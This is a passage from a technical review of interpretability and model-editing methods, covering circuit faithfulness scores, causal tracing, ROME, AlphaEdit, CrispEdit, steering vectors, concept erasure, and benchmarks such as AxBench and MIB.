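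A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5, averaging first gives $3.5/4.1$, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Scores for single prompts varied widely in the real data too, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average while matching it poorly on many individual prompts.

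These results make it hard to trust any single faithfulness score on its own, or to compare scores from studies that used different ablations. They cast less doubt on the findings about what particular heads do, such as the evidence that name movers copy names, because Wang and colleagues tested those in other ways.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a task's circuit is the same across examples and different from other tasks' circuits. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each example, they selected the 10% of units ranked highest by attribution patching with integrated gradients. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of its examples.

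| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, but removing the circuit for one task reduced performance on the other tasks about as much as on that one. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed from one example to the next. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons.

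The circuits depended more on the discovery method than on the task. On a scale where 1 means identical, circuits found by two different methods for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while circuits found by the same method for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats one method's output as "the" circuit for a behaviour.

The low specificity is easier to explain, because removing whole MLP blocks will hurt performance on nearly any task. Li and Subramani also compared sets of components, not the connections between them, so two tasks that use the same components in different ways would look alike. Their results are better evidence against using these circuits to switch off a single behaviour than against using them to understand one.

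*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, a faster method for discovering circuits. It records activations on many inputs, without intervening on the model, and fits a regression that predicts each component's activation from those of a small number of earlier components. Yin, Wei and colleagues tested it on 17 cases with known or widely accepted circuits, counting each missing or extra connection as an error.

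| Method | Average errors per circuit | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as the most accurate established method and made slightly more errors. But it uses regression, which can link values that vary together even when neither causes the other. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. Telling such a link from a causal one would require an intervention.

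Yin and colleagues also used CircuitLasso to select SAE features at a single layer for a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The training data linked profession to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and an intervention-based method took 908. Neither figure includes the time a person spent reading the features to decide which ones were about gender. After removing those features and retraining the classifier, they reached 96.9% accuracy. A sparse probe on SAE features reached 95.0%, so on this model most of the benefit was available without a circuit. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso reached 94.2% and the sparse probe reached 84.0%.

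The difference between 16 and 49 seconds is small compared with the days of human work that can follow. It matters more for dictionaries with many thousands of features per layer, where testing every connection by intervention is impractical.

### Questions that need a circuit

Questions about location rarely require circuit analysis. To find where GPT-J recalls the Space Needle's city, a researcher can restore the residual stream at each of the nine tokens and 28 layers in turn, which takes 252 forward passes. Similarly, as Miller and colleagues point out, the researchers who found the circuit for the athletes task only wanted to know where the model recalls the sport, so the circuit's low score under resampled ablation doesn't contradict their conclusion. Patching a few components is also enough to test whether the model uses a direction that a probe has found, or whether information passes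 from one word to another.

A circuit is worth building when a researcher wants to know how several steps combine. In the addition example, patching either of the two routes alone would show that it matters but not what the other contributes. A circuit is also worth building to learn whether a model works out an intermediate result before it answers, or to predict which unusual inputs will make it fail. The behaviour should also be narrow, with a clear right answer and a corrupted prompt that changes only one thing. A broad trait such as honesty has neither, and Conmy and colleagues warn that a vague behaviour is likely to yield a mixture of circuits that is hard to interpret.

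For an open model with transcoders, an attribution graph can provide a first hypothesis with little effort. Otherwise, attribution patching can reduce thousands of candidates to a few dozen, which activation patching can then measure properly. If the main links hold under a second type of ablation, and on individual prompts as well as on average, the researcher can stop, even if the diagram is incomplete. Mapping the remaining components takes much more work and seldom changes the answer to a specific question.

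## Which tool should be used to change a model?

Suppose a researcher wants GPT-J to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". Stating the false fact in the prompt may be enough. The researcher could also add a steering vector to the activations, fine-tune the model on examples, or edit its weights directly. A fifth tool, concept erasure, removes a property such as gender from the activations.

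| Tool | How long the effect lasts | Access needed | What it changes best | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | While the text stays in the prompt | Inputs only | Anything the model can follow as an instruction | Longer prompts, and other text may override the instruction |
| Steering vector | While the software keeps adding it | Activations | A topic, style or trait | Repetitive or incoherent text at high strength |
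| Concept erasure | While the projection runs, or for good if someone builds it into the weights | Activations or weights | One property, on all inputs | Loss of other information in the same directions |
| Fine-tuning | Until further training | Weights, or a provider's training service | A behaviour that examples can show | Loss of skills that the examples don't cover |
| Weight editing | Until further training | Weights | Particular facts | Changes to related facts, and general damage as edits accumulate |

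Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. LoRA, a version that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Weight editing is meant to be more precise, and its best-known methods begin by locating the fact to be changed within the model.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching in which random noise supplies the corrupted prompt. It compares three runs:

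1. In the clean run, the model reads the Space Needle prompt and the researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. This is the step that lowers GPT-J's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation at one token and layer. The model recalculates everything after it.

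The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where restoring an activation brings the answer back. Researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name.

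### ROME

To test this conclusion, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. This matrix, $W$, turns the neurons' responses into the MLP's output. ROME treats it as a lookup table. The neuron responses to a subject are the key $k$, and the output $v = Wk$ is the value that the key retrieves. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The researcher runs the model on the landmark's name after each of 50 short random texts, and averages the neuron responses at the name's last token, "le". The average is $k_*$. In GPT-J, the default is layer 6.
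2. Find the new value. An optimisation procedure searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at "le". The procedure also penalises changes to the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
3. Write the new pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

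Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the key now retrieves the new value. The matrix $C$ is computed from a sample of Wikipedia text and records which key directions are common, and its inverse reduces the update's effect on them. The update has rank one, so it can move outputs only along one direction, from the old value towards the new one.

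A toy example shows how this can affect other facts. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix. The Space Needle's key is $(1, 0)$, so its value is also $(1, 0)$, which stands for Seattle. The new value should be $(0, 1)$, for Paris. The update is then

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Another landmark has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with the Space Needle's key. As a side effect, the edit changes this landmark's value by $(-0.6, 0.6)$, which is 60% of the change to the Space Needle's value.

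Meng and colleagues measured this kind of spillover with CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that comes with reworded prompts and prompts about similar subjects. The table gives the results for single edits to GPT-J. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Method | Success on the edited prompt (%) | Success on reworded prompts (%) | Similar subjects still right (%) |
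|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on the change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the answer for nearly every similar subject, and the limited version often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME avoided both problems, but human readers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning. Its edits also work in only one direction, so a model that now puts the Space Needle in Paris may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with "the Space Needle". Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a way to study how models store facts, not as a practical tool.

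### Why the located layer may not be the best one to edit

Causal tracing barely helped predict how well edits to GPT-J would work, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing finds the right place to edit. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect for each fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

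Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other measures of success, including scores on reworded prompts and similar subjects. They then tried tasks closer to tracing itself, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

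An edit can succeed at a layer that tracing does not identify as important. Tracing measures which activations carry the answer in an ordinary run, whereas an edit only has to override that answer. Each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream, so if five layers each add 1 unit towards "Seattle", an edit that makes a sixth layer add 10 units towards "Paris" will outweigh them, even if that layer had no role in the original answer. Hase and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind as a hypothesis.

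The same reasoning weakens a common check on localization, editing the located component to see whether the behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at each location and found a case in which edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the full model. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence on its own that the chosen location originally produced the behaviour, and needs to be compared with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere.

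*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localization can guide edits if researchers use a better method to locate components. Recalling a fact involves looking it up in the MLPs and then extracting it for the answer. The paper argues that causal tracing and attribution patching select too many of the extraction components. Editing these can leave the fact itself in place, and the model may still reach it by another route. Editing the lookup components should be more robust. This fits the evidence on how models recall facts, but it requires researchers to work out what each component does before choosing where to edit.

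Results from 2026 are mixed on whether locating a behavior in a model helps to change it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics, such as writing a minus where a plus belongs. In all five models, the sign depended on a single direction in identifiable late layers. Yet the same intervention at those layers controlled the sign in only 4% of cases in one model and 93% in another. In some models, several components wrote the same information or later layers restored the original sign. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares LoRA training restricted to a few located layers with unrestricted LoRA training for correcting failures of AI agents. On a Qwen model, the restricted version trained 3.3 million weights instead of 15 million and did almost as well, scoring 0.225 against 0.205 (lower is better), while steering scored 0.385. The benefit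 varied across the five model families.

Testing an intervention at low strength first is more practical. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that a model's response to a weak steering intervention predicted the outcome of a stronger one well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.83 across three models. A fact's location added little to these predictions. For someone who only wants to change the model, a weak trial at several layers is therefore a better guide than a detailed trace.

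### From one fact to thousands

MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts by solving for all of them together and spreading the changes over several layers. Neither method guarantees that other facts survive. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, adds such a guarantee for a sample of existing knowledge. The keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia form the columns of a matrix $K_0$. AlphaEdit then builds a projection $P$ that keeps only the directions that these keys don't use, known as their null space. Projecting the update gives

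$$\Delta P K_0 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so every key in the sample retrieves the same value as before.

In the toy example, protecting the second landmark means removing the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the update. What remains of the Space Needle's key is $(0.64, -0.48)$. Scaling this so that the edit still has its full effect gives

$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

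The Space Needle's value still moves by $(-1, 1)$. For the other landmark, the multiplier is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0$, so its value doesn't change. But with only two dimensions, protecting a third landmark with a different key would leave no direction free for the edit. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they can still run out of free directions.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's success rate on CounterFact was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT already reached 98.6%, so AlphaEdit had little room to improve on it. AlphaEdit's protection was also incomplete, as the score for similar subjects in Llama 3 still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Its guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and is approximate because AlphaEdit treats rarely used directions as unused.

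Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, nearly matched the original paper's success rates for 2,000 edits on the same models. Results on newer models were uneven, with a success rate of 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2-2B rescales the MLP's output after the edited matrix, so the value AlphaEdit writes may not reach the residual stream unchanged. The method also failed on Phi-3, although the test barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on that model even before editing.

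After 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to between 48% and 49% on all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested at that scale, about what guessing between the old and new answers would give. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J's rate had risen back to 97.8%, and they could not explain why. In Llama 3 8B, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of when to refuse a request also fell sharply after about 5,000. Even at 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

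### Tests under realistic conditions

An edited model can have a 99% success rate and still write incoherent text because the usual tests don't require it to write a complete answer by itself. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the inflation in published results to two testing practices. One is teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer, so one mistake can't lead to another. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. In realistic question answering, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of Llama-2-7b-chat's mistakes, compared with roughly 96% in standard tests.

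Cutting answers to the correct length hid more errors than teacher forcing did. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's answers were right 95.4% of the time when they were cut this way, but 47.8% when the model ended them itself. Edited models often gave the right name and then repeated it endlessly or added something false. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Simple fine-tuning of one layer averaged 40.5% across three models. MEMIT did better when all the edits were made in a single batch, but no method reached 30% with 1,000 edits in the tests of different batch sizes, which used Llama 3 8B.

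Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) designed *CrispEdit* with these tests in mind. CrispEdit fine-tunes several MLP layers on the new facts, but restricts the changes to directions that hardly affect the model's performance on ordinary text. If $\theta_0$ is the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones, the loss on that text rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0)^{\top} H (\theta - \theta_0)$$

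where $H$ measures curvature, or how sharply the loss rises in each direction. Suppose that a model has two weights, and that moving them by $a$ and $b$ raises the loss by $100a^2 + 0.01b^2$. Moving the first weight by 1 costs 100, while moving the second by 1 costs 0.01, so CrispEdit would change only the second.

AlphaEdit requires the edited layer to give the same outputs as before on the sampled facts. CrispEdit requires only that the model's final predictions stay almost the same, so it can change the weights in more directions. It also doesn't need to locate a fact or identify its subject. The table covers 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, drawn from the question-answering dataset ZsRE. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

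| Method | Edited facts right, with an instruction (%) | Edited facts right, question alone (%) | MMLU | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 9 h 27 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 5 min |
| LoRA | 9.1 | 18.7 | 67.8 | 71.0 | 47 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 4 min |

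CrispEdit is clearly the best here at preserving the model's other abilities, and it was also the best on two further datasets. It leads less consistently in making edits work. On questions without an instruction, AlphaEdit beat it by 50.5% to 38.4% on CounterFact and by 73.9% to 28.4% on WikiBigEdit. Since the most successful recent editor is a constrained form of fine-tuning, the distinction between editing and fine-tuning now means less than it did for ROME.

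A correct answer after an edit may not reflect a real change in the model's stored knowledge. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes tests with negated questions. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should not complete "The Space Needle is not in the city of" with "Paris". Locate-then-edit methods scored very well when the edit and the question were both positive or both negative, but very poorly once the scoring accounted for pairs in which only one was negative. This suggests that the edits mostly tie the subject to a new word. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) similarly reports that editing methods with scores above 90 on standard tests have clear weaknesses on a broader one.

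Edits also usually weaken when the model is later fine-tuned. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found this even when the training data had nothing to do with the edited facts. AlphaEdit protects other knowledge by writing into directions that the model hardly uses, but this also leaves its edits vulnerable, because nothing stops later training from overwriting them. Anyone who edits a model and then fine-tunes it should test the edits again.

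### Steering vectors and concept erasure

A steering vector is often the same difference of means that can serve as a probe, here between texts that express a concept and texts that don't. Researchers usually scale it to length 1. While the model runs, software adds the vector to the activation $h$ at each token in a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept. Other methods learn $v$ by training or take it from an SAE feature or a single neuron.

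Concept erasure instead removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$, using the same projection as amnesic probing. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$, while erasure gives $(0, 4)$. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, but erasure changes an activation only as much as the concept is present in it. Erasure therefore suits cases where a model should ignore something, such as a person's gender when it predicts their profession. To make the erasure permanent, the researcher can multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $I - vv^{\top}$, so that none of them can write along $v$.

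Erasure has the same problems as amnesic probing. Other directions often still encode the concept, and removing many directions harms the model in general. Erasure therefore needs the same checks, which are to train a new probe to see whether the concept can still be recovered, and to compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to compare steering with the ordinary ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and used a language model to write 144 training examples for each. In the test, a model must work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A second model gives the answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,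 which is zero if any of them is zero. For each steering method, they used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to calculate the score.

AxBench also tests concept detection, which means recognising whether a text expresses the concept. The figures below are averages over two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
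|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The average combines different results from the two models. On the 2B model, prompting scored about 0.71, roughly the same as LoReFT and slightly more than full fine-tuning. On the 9B model, prompting rose to 1.07, while LoReFT reached only 0.77 and the steering methods improved little or got worse. Larger models follow instructions better, so steering may fall even further behind prompting on the much larger models in use today.

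The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. The direction that best separates two sets of texts may not be one that the rest of the network responds to. The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose SAE features, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

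Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tried to make four models mention simple topics such as yoga or coffee, and measured how coherent the text remained. The best interpretability method was the logit lens, which reads an activation as scores for words in the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues reversed this step to write a chosen word into the activation. This method succeeded about half the time before coherence suffered noticeably. Probes with 100% accuracy on their test data needed much larger changes to the activations. On the three models that could follow instructions, asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any intervention. Prompting also generally worked better for religious references, gendered language and French.

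Both comparisons use tasks that suit prompting, because a request to mention yoga is easy to put into words. Their results are weaker evidence about traits that are hard to describe, or about cases where the model doesn't follow the instruction.

### Better steering vectors, and their failures

SAEs did poorly partly because of how their features were chosen. An SAE feature that is active on text about coffee doesn't necessarily make the model write about coffee. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that most features either respond to a concept in the input or make the model write about it, but not both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE score on AxBench. With features chosen this way, SAEs did better than the other steering methods on the later of two layers in Gemma-2-9B.

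Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought SAEs close to the LoRA score by using labelled examples to select and name the features. This makes SAEs competitive for steering but removes their main advantage, that they need no labels. LoRA was itself well behind prompting in the original results, and *AxBench*'s prompting score has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which trains vectors to act only on the prompt's tokens, obtained 1.079 for ordinary prompting on Gemma-2-9B. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains vectors on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without.

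A steering vector can work well on average and still fail on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the same vector moves some prompts strongly, leaves others unchanged and pushes some the wrong way. Small changes in wording often stop a vector from working. Moderate steering can reduce general ability only slightly, by a couple of percentage points on MMLU in one study, but stronger steering makes the text worse. Wu and colleagues also found that, for every method, answers became less relevant as strength increased.

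*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) shows that strong steering could force a model to answer in the chosen language while its text became repetitive or drifted off the subject. A test that checked only the language of the answer would have missed these problems. Steering towards English worked over a wider range of strengths than steering away from it, so a strength that works in one direction may fail in the other.

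### Matching the tool to the change

If a person can state the desired behaviour in a sentence and controls the prompt, prompting should come first. It had the best scores in both comparisons, requires no access to the model's internals, and is easy to undo. It also suits facts that change often, since the weights don't have to be edited at each update. However, the instruction has to be present every time, and a determined user may get around it.

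Fine-tuning is the better choice for lasting changes to tone, error handling or other behavior that applies to many kinds of input, provided good examples are available. In Ikram and colleagues' tests, LoRA kept most general skills intact but was poor at inserting thousands of separate facts. CrispEdit has the strongest evidence so far for that task, and AlphaEdit is an alternative on models whose design suits it. ROME remains useful for experiments on a single fact. Before relying on any edited model, a researcher should have it generate full answers, test it on related facts and negations, and repeat a few general tests.

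Steering vectors are most useful for adjusting the strength of an effect or testing whether a direction influences the model at all. They can also be applied only when a probe detects a problem, which does not affect how the model handles other inputs. Concept erasure suits the narrower case where the model should not use a property anywhere. It is a poor way to remove a single fact, because the directions it erases usually carry other information too.

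## How can methods of different kinds be measured against each other?

AxBench could rank prompting, fine-tuning and steering vectors in one table because all of them were used for the same task, getting a concept into a model's answer. Most interpretability methods are used for different tasks. Researchers score a probe by its accuracy, an SAE by how well it rebuilds activations from a few features, a circuit by how much of the model's performance it recovers, and a steering vector by how far it changes behaviour. These scores have no common scale, so a probe accuracy of 95% can't be compared directly with a circuit recovery of 87%.

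These methods can serve the same purpose but are often scored on different measures. Barez and colleagues point out that SAE features, circuits and difference-of-means vectors can all help to steer a model, but neither reconstruction error nor circuit recovery measures how well they do so. Even circuits are hard to compare with each other, because one study builds them from attention heads and another from learned features, which add the errors of the transcoder that produced them. Barez and colleagues also complain that many papers show only selected examples, leave out simple baselines, and favour explanations that are easy to understand over ones that match the model.

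### Five criteria

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers judge every method on the same five criteria and report all the results, including the bad ones.

| Criterion | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the chosen components account for? | Share of prompts on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
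| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds or reworded prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three formulas below |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation |

Several of these criteria need more than one measure. Suppose a method gives a head scores of 2, 4 and 6 on three prompts, and ablating the head has effects of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but the average error is 2 because each score is twice the actual effect. For stability, one measure is the range of results across reasonable settings divided by their mean. Results of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give $0.2/0.7$, or 0.29, where lower is better. Human interpretability can be measured by how much an explanation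 helps people predict the model's answers, regardless of how convincing it looks. If people predict 70% of the answers correctly with a circuit diagram and 65% without it, the diagram raises their accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Causal validity has the most exact definitions. Let $M$ be the model's average score on a behaviour, $M_{-S}$ its score after the researcher ablates a set of components $S$, and $M_S$ its score when everything outside $S$ is ablated instead. Then

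$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_S}{M}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

where $s(S,B)$ is the change in score on the target behaviour $B$ when the researcher ablates $S$, and the sum covers the target and a list of control behaviours.

For example, ablating a set of heads cuts a model's score on the target task from 0.80 to 0.20, so necessity is $1 - 0.20/0.80 = 0.75$. With only those heads active, the model scores 0.60, so sufficiency is $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$. The ablation also changes the scores on two control tasks by 0.10 and 0.05. The target score fell by 0.60, so specificity is $0.60/(0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.80$.

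### Why the scores need a baseline

A necessity of 0.75 may show only that removing that many heads damages the model. To find out, the researcher ablates random sets of the same size, since larger sets usually do more damage. If a typical random set cuts the score to 0.30, its necessity is 0.625, and most of the 0.75 doesn't depend on which heads the method chose. If a random set cuts the score only to 0.76, its necessity is 0.05, and the chosen heads clearly matter. Sufficiency needs the same comparison, because keeping enough components of any kind will preserve some of the behaviour.

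*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. The test can identify a worthless circuit, but it is too easy to help choose between two reasonable ones.

The scores also need to be corrected for guessing. If the task in the example has five possible answers, a model that guesses scores 0.20. In that case, the ablation destroyed the ability completely, even though necessity was only 0.75. Subtracting 0.20 from every score raises necessity to 1 and lowers sufficiency to $0.40/0.60$, or 0.67.

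Specificity depends on the list of controls. An ablation that damages every behaviour equally scores 0.33 with two controls and 0.10 with nine, so specificity scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same controls. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task.

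The five criteria don't combine into one number, and Barez and colleagues don't claim that their formulas are the only correct ones. A probe that detects one property isn't meant to be complete, so a low completeness score is no reason to reject it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) instead proposes falsifiability, reproducibility and the ability to predict behaviour as criteria, and concludes that none of four common families of methods, including probes and SAEs, meets all three.

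### Cost and access

Cost and access are not among the five criteria, but they often rule out a method before anyone has measured its quality.

| Method | What the researcher needs | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting tokens | Output probabilities | One run per token |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | One run per example, then a small classifier |
| SAE | Activations from a large body of text | A long training run, unless someone has released an SAE for the model |
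| Activation patching | Control over activations, and matched pairs of prompts | One run per component or connection, for each pair |
| Attribution patching | Gradients, and matched pairs of prompts | A few runs per pair |
| Weight editing | The weights | Minutes to hours, depending on the method and number of edits |

*MechRL* (2026) compares circuits only when they are equally faithful, and counts a circuit as better if it is smaller or if the method needs fewer forward passes to find it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends attribution patching with integrated gradients as its default. One alternative it offers replaces the straight path between the clean and corrupted values with a different path, which can help where gradients are flat but takes about twice as much compute.

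None of these figures includes the time that people spend writing prompt pairs, labelling examples or reading results. That can easily outweigh the computation.

### MIB's test of circuit methods

The broadest shared test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025). It fixes the models, prompts and corrupted prompts so that results from different groups are comparable. The tasks are the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The organisers score submissions on a private test set.

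In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections, and the organisers build circuits from the top 0.1% of connections, the top 0.2%, and so on up to all of them. For each circuit $C$ they calculate a recovery score $f(C)$ from logit differences, as in activation patching. Here 0 means that the circuit does no better than the model with everything ablated, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Two scores summarise $f$ across all sizes $k$, measured as a fraction of the model's connections:

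$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If $f$ were 1.5 at every size, CPR would rise to 1.5 and CMD would worsen to 0.5. Circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does therefore improve CPR but worsen CMD. This makes CPR suitable for finding components that help performance, and CMD for explaining what the model does.

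The first three columns of figures give CMD (lower is better). The last column gives the AUROC (higher is better) for telling real connections from others in a small network whose true circuit is known.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
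| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |

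Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across both scores. The version over activations did nearly as well on CMD but repeats the calculation for every layer. With five steps, it needs about 160 forward passes on a 32-layer model, compared with about five for the input version. The dashes mark methods that were too slow or needed too much memory to run on the larger model.

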